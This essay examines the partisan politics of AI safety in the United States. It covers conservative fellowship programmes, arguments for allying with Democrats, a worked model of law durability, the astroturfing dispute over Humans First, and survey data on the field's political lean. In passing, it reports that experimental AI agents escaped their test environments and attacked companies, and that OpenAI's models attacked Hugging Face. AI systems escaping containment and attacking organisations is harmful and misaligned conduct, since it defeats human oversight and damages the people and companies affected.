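The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that conservative institutions may produce opponents of AI safety policy as readily as supporters. Aiden Buzzetti, a graduate of the foundation's first cohort, is an obvious example. He is president of the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group. *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the group, attacks effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, accuses fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving of placing "EA-aligned personnel" across the government, and calls for scrutiny of such programmes and aggressive preemption of state AI laws.

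Buzzetti may well have held these views before taking the course. But the institutions also disagree with each other. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, two of the foundation's researchers filed a brief supporting the company, arguing that it was entitled to a fair process (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). After a court set the designation aside in August 2026, the America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon.

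The foundation is not a reliable ally of the AI safety field either. Its president, with Ball and another colleague, led an open letter for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which AI safety advocates might welcome because it could make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help. But Ball opposes mandatory licensing of advanced models, and the foundation welcomed Trump's voluntary scheme, in which companies may give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release.

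One answer is that training is meant to help officials understand the subject, whatever they then decide. Someone who knows how models work may oppose a licensing law for good reasons, but is less likely to dismiss every warning as a hoax. The America First Policy Institute offers some encouragement, because it took the danger seriously without concluding that the government needed new powers to deal with it. On 11 September 2026, two weeks after criticising the ruling in Anthropic's favour, it published a report on how experimental AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked at least ten companies, and how to prevent this happening again. Four days later, according to the institute's *AI and Emerging Technology*, its new AI chair, Michael Faulkender, called for the government to use its existing powers to deal with national security risks.

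Training conservative experts will satisfy people who want better-informed Republicans more than people who want votes for a particular bill. Donors who fund it to get those votes are taking a considerable risk. They could reduce that risk by choosing fellows who already agree with them, but the fellows would then owe their places to an outside donor's agenda, which is what Republican officials were suspicious of in the first place.

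## The view that AI safety can take a side

Some advocates think the AI safety field should accept that its natural allies are on the left, work with them openly, and push for strong rules whenever Democrats hold power. They would redirect the money and effort spent on winning over Republicans. They argue that this outreach takes years and may create opponents, while many Democrats already want to regulate AI companies.

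### What a committed party can offer

Effective altruists were already having this argument in 2019, when they debated online whether to fund Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. One thought the most likely "strongly negative" result was that AI safety would become a standard quarrel between Republicans and Democrats. Kyle Bogosian, who rated the candidates in *Candidate scoring system recommendations*, replied that this probably wouldn't happen and might not be so bad if it did.

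Bogosian argued that much major policy has come from partisan efforts, because a party that takes up a cause brings new supporters with it. Those supporters can pass laws when they are in power, and when they are not, they can still press agencies for small administrative changes while sympathetic donors fund work outside government. Bogosian also argued that both parties can more easily ignore a proposal that offends neither. Bogosian conceded that neutrality was better, all else being equal, but denied that it was worth holding back policy proposals to protect it.

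The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 with no Republican votes, and the 2017 tax cuts passed with no Democratic votes. Negotiating with the other party can also achieve little. Senate Democrats spent much of the summer of 2009 negotiating over health care with three Republicans, none of whom voted for the final law. An advocate who thinks companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI models may likewise fear that months of bargaining could reduce the licence to a reporting requirement and still win few Republican votes.

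The AI safety field also has few activists of its own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI regardless and that organised constituencies would shape the result. McCoy thought the field could never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and would need allied groups whose members would turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres rather than extinction.

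### Making Democrats the party that controls AI companies

In the progressive version of this argument, the main problem is who controls AI. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a member of the campaign group Guardrails urged Democrats to "own this issue" in an article on the progressive site Common Dreams. The writer said that technology companies had retained 234 lobbyists on AI policy in six months, and that some of the industry's leading political operatives were Democrats, including former aides to the Clintons and Chuck Schumer. The article was therefore criticizing part of the Democratic Party as well as Republicans. The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats* compares the situation to the 2008 financial crisis, when, it argues, the party wasted public anger at Wall Street.

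Another essay in Common Dreams, by a veteran of anti-war and anti-racism campaigns, connects this to the AI safety field's concerns. Researchers ask whether an AI system will reliably do what people intend. The essay argues that it also matters whose intentions the system follows, because a model that perfectly obeyed a dictator or a company chasing profit could still be a disaster for everyone else. The essay also takes seriously the possibility that nobody could control a system much more intelligent than humans. It calls for licences and independent safety tests for large training runs, and for a moratorium on new data centres and chips intended for the largest models until developers meet enforceable standards. It would exempt ordinary computing, such as that used by hospitals and universities.

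Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest to this position among elected politicians. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss the danger of uncontrolled AI. But the wider progressive programme focuses mostly on other issues. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) lists Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres, Elizabeth Warren's tax on AI companies, and a plan from Representative Ro Khanna to hire a million people for public works and technical training. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would end up dropping existential risk. There is some reason to worry about this, because in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

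The Democratic Party has also been slow to accept the role. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates about Sanders's demand that AI executives "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Axios also found separate proposals, mostly from the party's left, that had not gained wide support among other Democrats in Congress (*Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI faced complaints about their ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock, The Nation (2025) reported.

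Supporters can reasonably reply that a party is easiest to influence before it has settled on a position. One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay that argues for nonpartisanship, thought the field had missed its chance years ago. The reader argued that if safety-minded people had joined the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives and might have fought the AI companies from outside instead of going to work for them.

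### The case for keeping AI out of party politics

Voters, like officials, mostly judge technical claims by who makes them. Once people associate a claim about AI with one party, the other party's voters have a reason to discount it before hearing the evidence, and their representatives have less to gain from acting on it.

So far this has not happened much with AI. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Concern about AI exceeded excitement by three to one, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one, and differences between the parties were negligible. Because many of the respondents who favour standards are Republicans, a Democratic strategist who tried to win this majority by presenting safety standards as a Democratic cause would risk losing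 their support.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes an imaginary astronomer who discovers that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how serious the asteroid was. The essay accepts that licensing, export controls and treaties are political and that the field has to argue for them. It objects to activists attaching anything else to them, such as their opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organisations be formally nonpartisan, perhaps with an exception for endorsing candidates because of their positions on AI, and that they seek champions in both parties.

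A party alliance makes that separation very difficult. Someone who campaigns with Sanders for safety tests also campaigns, at least by association, for higher taxes on billionaires. In *The Flood*, Leicht hopes that donors can steer AI legislation away from partisan conflict and fears that the 2028 primaries will push both parties towards crude populism.

The other danger is that policy changes whenever power changes hands, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that Congress passed fewer major environmental laws after the subject became partisan, although *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* calls the larger report behind it badly flawed.

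Taking a side also faces a practical obstacle, because one party can seldom legislate alone. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee studied 254 priorities of congressional majority parties over about 30 years. Only 10 of them, or 4%, became clear successes without support from the minority party and its leaders, according to the University of Maryland. Democrats had 60 Senate seats when the Senate first passed the Affordable Care Act. The 2017 tax cuts avoided the filibuster through a special procedure for budget measures, which would probably exclude a rule about testing AI models. Even after their gains in November, Democrats will be short of 60 seats. They could win the presidency in 2028 and still need either Republican votes or an end to the filibuster.

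Taking a side is more realistic in the states, where one party often controls both the legislature and the governorship. Axios reported in May 2026 that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, was about to sign a major AI safety bill. But one-party control does not guarantee a strong law. The Nation repeated a report that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, had replaced the text of her legislature's AI safety bill with language that technology companies preferred.

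### How long laws last

Federal statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, catalogued major repeals from 1877 to 2012. The repeals came in bursts, mostly when the majority party was united and had recently regained power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1995. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, adds that repeals were the least likely to pass of five kinds of bill introduced over 60 years. A law is most at risk of repeal in its first decade. After that, the people who benefit from it have usually organised to defend it. Republicans campaigned against the Affordable Care Act for years, but when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2017, they managed only to cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero.

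An AI safety law would have fewer natural defenders than a law that provides health insurance. Health insurance goes to identifiable people who notice if they lose it, whereas the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is spread over everyone and is invisible if the law works. The costs would fall on a handful of very rich companies, which would have good reason to keep lobbying for repeal.

Ragusa thought that two Biden-era laws, the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS Act, both had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. In July 2025 Republicans cut back many of the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, which had passed without any Republican votes. In the same bill they increased the tax credit for chip factories in the CHIPS Act, which 17 Republican senators had supported. This is consistent with the argument for bipartisan laws, but it is only one pair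 of cases, and subsidies for chip factories appeal to Republicans for other reasons.

Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) offers some support to the partisan side. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. They counted a law as durable if later laws left the original bargain alone, so a law that Congress strengthened would count as changed. Still, divided government also affected durability, and in 2027 and 2028 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president.

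Passing a policy can have very long-lasting effects. Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* compares state policies that narrowly won referendums with others that narrowly lost. A century later, just under 80% of the winners were in force, as were just under 40% of the losers. But policies that received a lot of news coverage were less likely to last, and proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Both findings suggest that these figures overstate the lasting effect of passing a federal AI law.

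### A strong law that may not last against a weaker one that may

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Democrats take full control of the government in January 2029 and can pass one of two laws. The first requires a licence to train the most powerful models and does 10 units of good a year. The second requires companies to publish safety plans and follow them, does 4 units of good a year, and has support from both parties. Republicans take full control four years later. There is an 80% chance that they immediately repeal the first law and a 10% chance that they repeal the second.

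Over 12 years, the strong law would be in force for an average of 4 + (0.2 × 8) = 5.6 years and do 56 units of good. The weaker law would average 4 + (0.9 × 8) = 11.2 years and do 44.8 units. The strong law does more good on average, even though it will probably last only four years. Since the weaker law lasts twice as long on average, the strong one is better whenever it does more than twice as much good a year.

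The result changes easily, however. Each row below alters one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Strong law | Weaker law |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56 | 44.8 |
| Republicans are certain to repeal the strong law | 40 | 44.8 |
| The weaker law does 6 units of good a year | 56 | 67.2 |
| Only the first four years matter | 40 | 16 |
| Only the last eight years matter | 16 | 28.8 |
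| The strong law has a 30% chance of passing and the weaker one 60% | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| Repeal of the strong law brings a backlash that does 3 units of harm a year | 36.8 | 44.8 |

The strong law does more good than the weaker one unless its chance of repeal exceeds 94%, which is far higher than the research on repeals would suggest for a federal statute. Timing matters more than the chance of repeal. Someone who expects the worst danger within a few years should care little about what happens in 2035, and would prefer the strong law if both were available today. But the strong law would have to pass on party lines, which couldn't happen until at least 2029. If the weaker law could pass in 2027 with Trump's signature, it would do another 8 units of good before then, bringing its total close to the strong law's.

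In Congress, the chance of passing probably decides which law is the better bet. With the original numbers, the weaker law is better if it is more than 1.25 times as likely to pass as the strong one, and the filibuster likely makes the real ratio much higher. In a state that Democrats firmly control, the two laws may be about equally likely to pass, which makes the argument for the strong law much better, although federal preemption could then have the same effect as repeal.

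The backlash is the hardest part to estimate. It might be a ban on state AI laws, or just Republican officials refusing to listen to warnings about AI because they associate them with Democrats. Two people who agree on every other estimate could still reach opposite conclusions about partisanship if one expects a large backlash and the other expects none.

### Separate campaigns on the left and right

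One left-wing proposal is for progressives and conservatives to campaign for AI safety separately and in their own ways, instead of siding with a single party or building a carefully neutral movement. They would support each other where they could, without pretending to agree about anything else. A union could demand safety tests because it distrusts billionaires, and a church group could demand them because it wants to protect children. Nobody would have to feign allegiance, which AE Studio warned against after meeting with Republicans.

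Alliances between left and right work best for stopping a bill. The conservatives who organised against the ban on state AI laws in 2025 did not need to agree with Democrats about what those laws should contain. Passing a federal law is harder because the allies have to agree on a text, and a union that wants compensation for lost jobs may not accept a bill that a church group likes.

Campaigns aimed at the left and the right also cannot be kept entirely separate. Republican voters will see what progressives say about AI, and one campaign's attack on Trump can embarrass the other. Humans First has tried to reach both sides under one name, with a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters and McCoy's work on the left, which makes the connection easy to find. Separate names would help only if the conservative campaign also had its own leaders and donors, since a Republican who learned that the same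 people paid for both would have good reason to ask who was really in charge.

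## The view that recruiting on the right is a disguise

Some conservatives and allies of the AI industry think efforts to recruit Republicans to AI safety are dishonest. They say effective altruist donors with left-leaning values want regulation that conservatives would reject if the donors proposed it themselves, so the donors pay conservatives to ask for it. AE Studio's advice to find genuine conservatives would not reassure these critics, because a sincere conservative would hide the donors' role better than someone pretending to be one.

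### The critics' case

The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel makes this case at length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He writes that EA's donors are "all Bay Area progressives" and that conservatives associate its main organisations with the technology companies they blame for censorship. He argues that an open EA campaign for AI rules would win no Republican support, so the movement had to build a group that seemed to originate outside EA.

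Schachtel worries mainly about enforcement. He expects institutions with no meaningful conservative representation to decide which AI outputs count as harmful, so conservatives would have helped to pass what he regards as a censorship law. This argument does not require anyone to be insincere, because a Republican could truly want to protect children from chatbots and still end up with a regulator that few Republicans would have chosen.

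According to the Washington Examiner, the Bull Moose Project put EA-linked spending at $5.9 billion over six years and said the EA movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", while its staff, donors and agenda stayed overwhelmingly Democratic. The $5.9 billion includes nonprofit grants and spending on left-of-centre political causes, so it does not show how much anyone spent on recruiting conservatives.

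### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

By November 2025, David Sacks was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. The whole administration took up the theme in the week of 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for slower AI development. Scribner (2026) collected the statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and Sacks repeated his charge. By 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign that presented effective altruists as the enemy, as Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

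A memo began circulating in the White House the following week. It accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo also mentioned abortion and veganism, and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network. Both siblings deny being effective altruists.

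eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls this a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. It is better evidence of what people around Trump think will persuade him than of official policy. The dislike of Amodei was older than the memo. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting with Trump because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for him.

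Most of these attacks concern the people who worry about AI, not whether they are right. Nolan and Forlini see them as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. In a Politico poll they cite, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Effective altruists, who mostly lean left, are an easier target than the wider public. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, admitted to AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He also said that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had.

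Some critics of EA have nearly the opposite complaint. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

### What conservative investigations found

Several conservative outlets investigated the network that autumn. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Wang (2026) went further in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

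Much of Wang's evidence concerns an open letter of 28 July 2026, in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang found that one of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for an EA-linked funder. The other leader had donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political action committee funded mostly by Public First, which is itself funded mainly by Anthropic.

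Anyone can check these links, but they do not show premeditation. People who share a worldview often share employers and funders, and they may react similarly to the same news without a plan. The letter came a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's models, and that disclosure was reason enough for worried employees to sign.

Rasley, in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He accepted that AI might need watching but objected that METR's staff were "globalists" who believed in open borders and promoted effective altruism. This is a cruder version of Schachtel's worry about enforcement, and it could lead even Republicans who want some outside testing to reject a proposal for it.

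### How Humans First began

The astroturfing charge rests mostly on one group, Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest history of it and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, objects to transhumanism, the hope that technology can free people from the limits of being human. He thinks it should especially trouble Christians. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", and around then he began thinking about a movement that could unite Bannon's audience with disaffected liberals. He never believed that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he found that his concerns overlapped with those of people who did.

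In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit. He says they started discussing Humans First that summer. People at CAIS asked around for someone to lead the conservative half of Humans First. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party, had founded several pro-Trump groups and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She did not take part in the attack.

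In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California. CAIS provided an initial loan. The group launched in March as a nonpartisan organisation, with Kremer leading its right wing and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, leading its left. Spitfire News counted nine town halls that month, starting in Florida.

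One of these meetings drew about 75 people to a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour in, Sacks shared an essay by Schachtel about the group and called it "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk passed it on, calling the essay "troubling".

Schachtel claimed that CAIS had picked Allen to give the project conservative credentials. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." CAIS denied that effective altruism was behind the group and wrote that the less influence it had on AI safety, the better. Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organiser who came from the climate campaign Sunrise Movement, confirmed that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money, and said the group would repay the loan from donations.

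### The rebranding and the astroturfing charge

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it had become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an America First AI policy, with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right had different vocabularies and worked in completely different ways, and told Transformer that a movement's members have to trust the people they work with. Transformer thought criticism of the group's origins had also played a significant part in the change. The two explanations are compatible, since the criticism gave conservatives a reason to distrust an alliance with the left.

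The left wing was to become a separate organisation. McCoy worked on the split and then left. Allen, who had the idea for the group, also left just as it became officially conservative, because he did not want to belong to either camp. Kremer's new staff and advisers included several veterans of Trump's campaigns and first administration.

None of this satisfied the critics. In June, Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that the group's website used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. The group may have kept the platform from its nonpartisan months. Berrien also described the nonpartisan label as a retreat from "America First", but the group had called itself nonpartisan first. In July, Curtis (2026) alleged on the conservative site Townhall that a hidden left-wing network was behind conservative opposition to AI and data centres (*There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network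 Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion*).

Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that it had never taken his money. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so any link to him is indirect. But Kremer later told Transformer that Humans First still had not repaid CAIS, and she would not say how much it owed. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

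Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised or funded from elsewhere as a spontaneous grassroots movement. Humans First came fairly close to this at its launch. Staff at CAIS, an established nonprofit, had set it up and lent it money, yet it described itself as a movement of everyday people. The Dossier complained that its website did not name the founders. But an organiser had confirmed CAIS's role to a national news outlet by the end of the launch month.

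The charge fits the later protests less well. Humans First called a national day of protest against data centres for 18 July, with rallies planned in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). A political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated. Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people demonstrating in New Jersey in wildfire smoke and flooding rain, at a protest that a local resident had helped to organise. Their anger was real, but it was about a local data centre and was not especially conservative. Those who spoke to the reporter were Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and few of them knew more about Humans First than its name.

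### Whether seed money makes a conviction false

The critics can show that people linked to EA helped to start Humans First, but that does not mean its conservatives are insincere. Money cannot have bought a belief that someone already held, and Allen says he held his before the money arrived. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, before Humans First existed. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she did so because Texas had just passed a law to protect children, which the ban would have undone.

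Kremer's concern about AI may be entirely sincere, but it is harder to judge because there is less of a record from before she took the role. Steinhauser recommended her for her skill at organising, not for anything she had said about AI. Kremer told The New York Times, in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), that the "monster of social media" and a lack of regulation had drawn her in.

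Schachtel concedes that the scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might be genuine. He writes that the coalition's architects did not build such views: "They harvested them." This is a stronger objection than the charge of insincerity. A donor who cannot change what conservatives think can still pay for a national tour by one who is worried about AI and offer nothing to one who is not. Republicans would then hear from more worried conservatives than they would otherwise.

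But funders of every cause choose which advocates to support. Democrats dismissed the Tea Party as astroturf in 2009, when Kremer was one of its leaders. Selective funding can make a view seem more common than it is, but polls can check how common it is. In a 2025 Pew survey that Transformer cites, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so Humans First did not have to invent that concern. Critics can still fairly object if anyone presents this concern as support for everything the AI safety field wants, because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

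Another test is whether a group ever does anything its sponsor might dislike. In March Humans First was asking politicians to refuse money from the major AI companies, presumably including Anthropic, the company its critics most often link to EA. It has since turned to data centres, a subject not closely related to CAIS's research on AI safety, and announced a bus tour against them for September. That month Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, described an anti-data-centre bus tour through key midterm states as a further complication for Republican candidates in tight races. Kremer's supporters might see her willingness to annoy her own party as a sign of conviction, while her critics would see it as help for the Democrats.

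The critics also disagree with each other about what is wrong with Kremer. Nathan Leamer, who co-leads the advocacy arm of the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future, criticized her as a real radical rather than a fake one, comparing her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille.

### Who pays for the other side

AI companies and investors spend far more on politics than Humans First appears to. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

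These donors also tailor their message to the audience. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups that favour regulation do something similar. Public First PAC sent $740,000 to a committee that backs Democrats and $300,000 to its Republican counterpart, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

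The closest comparison is Innovation Council Action, which promised in March to spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that it does not have to name its donors and that its leader, Taylor Budowich, does not plan to. Budowich was Trump's White House deputy chief of staff. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes him as a key figure in the effort to undermine the 2020 election result. Both groups evidently wanted a leader whose loyalty to Trump was beyond question.

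Sacks publicly welcomed Innovation Council Action when it launched. In November, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the group's three directors were senior executives at Sacks's investment firm. Schachtel wrote the best-known attack on Humans First's funding, and Sacks made it famous. Schachtel is now one of Innovation Council Action's policy advisers, though the group will not name its own funders.

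This does not make Schachtel wrong about who founded Humans First. Innovation Council Action is open about supporting Trump's agenda and does not claim to be a spontaneous movement, so the astroturfing charge would fit it less well. But anyone who thinks hidden money discredits a group's opinions would have to discount the opinions of both groups.

### What disclosure could show

The main question for an outsider is whether a group could keep saying the same things without its main backer. If so, the backer is assisting a movement, whereas a backer that could change the message or shut the group down is closer to sponsoring one.

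The amounts and terms of funding matter as well as who provided it. CAIS's loan might have covered Humans First's first month or its first year. CAIS might be able to demand repayment at any time, or it might quietly forgive the loan, which would make it a gift. If Humans First reports by calendar year, its first tax return is not due until May 2027. The return should show what the group owes, but the public version does not have to include donors' names.

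Humans First could easily have named its founders, Zhang and Agarwal, and their employer on its website from the first day. Because it didn't, critics who found the incorporation papers could present CAIS's role as a secret they had uncovered.

The most important question is who controls a group, which is usually what outsiders know least about. A group could publish who appoints its board, who can dismiss its chair, whether a funder approves its statements, and whether any grant or loan depends on the positions it takes. TechCongress already says publicly that its funders have no say over fellows. Kremer could answer much of the charge against her by showing that CAIS has no say over Humans First. The same questions apply to Innovation Council Action and the Alliance for a Better Future.

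## How far the AI safety field leans left

All four views share the premise that the AI safety field leans left. The field does lean heavily left, but nobody seems to have surveyed the people who work on AI policy in Washington, who matter most to this argument. The existing surveys cover effective altruists, many of whom have nothing to do with AI, and technical researchers, few of whom work on policy. Donation records and fellowship placements cover some of the people missing from the surveys, but both are easy to overinterpret.

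### Surveys of effective altruists and AI researchers

The largest source is the EA Survey, which invites people involved in effective altruism to describe themselves as left, centre-left, centre, centre-right, right, libertarian or something else. In 2024, 2,078 people took part, and those on the left outnumbered those on the right by more than 15 to 1. Seventy percent chose left or centre-left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, and 4.5% centre-right or right.

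Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody can check how well the survey's volunteer respondents represent the movement. The organisers suspect that people who are only loosely involved are underrepresented. The survey is also international, and a Dutch respondent may mean something different by "centre-left" than an American does. But the American respondents lean, if anything, further to the left than the rest. In 2022, 77% of them leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1.

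The lean has eased slightly since 2022, when about 77% of all respondents were on the left and 3% on the right. The number of respondents fell by about 40% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and one reader suspected that many left-wingers had quit the movement after its scandals. The organisers checked this by matching people who had answered both surveys. Of 228 who had called themselves left in 2022, 61 had moved to centre-left by 2024 and only one to centre-right. People on the left were also about as likely as centrists to drop out of the survey. Most of the change on the left therefore seems to come from people describing themselves a little more moderately.

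The share of respondents on the right grew mainly because far fewer other people answered in 2024. In 2022, 79 people chose centre-right or right. In 2024, 4.5% did, which is at most 94 people.

The two surveys in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also from 2024, sampled people more closely involved in AI safety. One covered about 125 alignment researchers, and the other covered about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Only six of the roughly 375 respondents, or under 2%, called themselves conservative.

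The two groups differed, however. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, and two (0.8%) were conservative. Among the alignment researchers, about 55% were progressive and four (3.2%) were conservative. Roughly 40% of the researchers were therefore neither, and many respondents across the two surveys wrote in their own label. Respondents who weren't conservative can't be assumed to be left-wing, especially the researchers, who also tended to value liberty more than the effective altruists did.

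AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites popular with the movement, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. A conservative engineer who works on AI safety but reads neither site would probably not have heard about the survey. Only four respondents were conservative, and even in a random sample of 125, that number would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

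There is also some reason to doubt AE Studio's other sample, of effective altruists. They considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health, whereas the most involved people in the EA Survey favoured causes like AI risk. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one of the EA Survey's organisers argued that differences in how involved the respondents were could not explain the discrepancy. If the two surveys reached different kinds of effective altruists, their results on political views may not be comparable.

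Neither survey gives separate political figures for people in policy jobs. In the 2024 EA Survey, 12.8% of highly involved respondents and 7.2% of the rest named government and policy as their main career plan, so the overall result mostly describes people with other plans.

### Comparison with American adults

YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* is the best comparison because it used a similar left–right question. Of the 3,288 adult citizens who answered in late 2024, 26% placed themselves left of centre, 24% in the centre and 34% right of centre, while 15% were not sure.

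| Group | Left of centre | Centre | Right of centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EA Survey, 2024 | 70% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists (AE Studio) | about 80% | – | 0.8% |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | about 55% | – | 3.2% |
| US adult citizens (YouGov) | 26% | 24% | 34% |
| US adult citizens under 30 (YouGov) | 28% | 28% | 21% |

The AE Studio rows show people who called themselves progressive or conservative, which does not quite match left and right, since someone on the centre-right may not identify as conservative. YouGov also did not offer "libertarian" as an answer, but counting every libertarian in the EA Survey as right-wing would only raise the survey's right-wing share from 4.5% to 11.8%, about a third of the national share. Pew Research Center (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by their political values, put 21% of them in its firmly right-wing groups alone,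 still much more than 11.8%.

### Who AI safety staff give money to

Donation records cover donors whether or not they would answer a survey, because federal campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. Anthropic is the most useful company to examine because it employs many safety researchers and its staff give generously.

Transformer's 2026 election tally, *Anthropic*, lists $5.29 million in donations from Anthropic employees to candidates and groups involved in AI politics. About $780,000 of that went directly to seven candidates, all Democrats. Another $790,000 went to Dream NYC, a group supporting one of the seven, Alex Bores.

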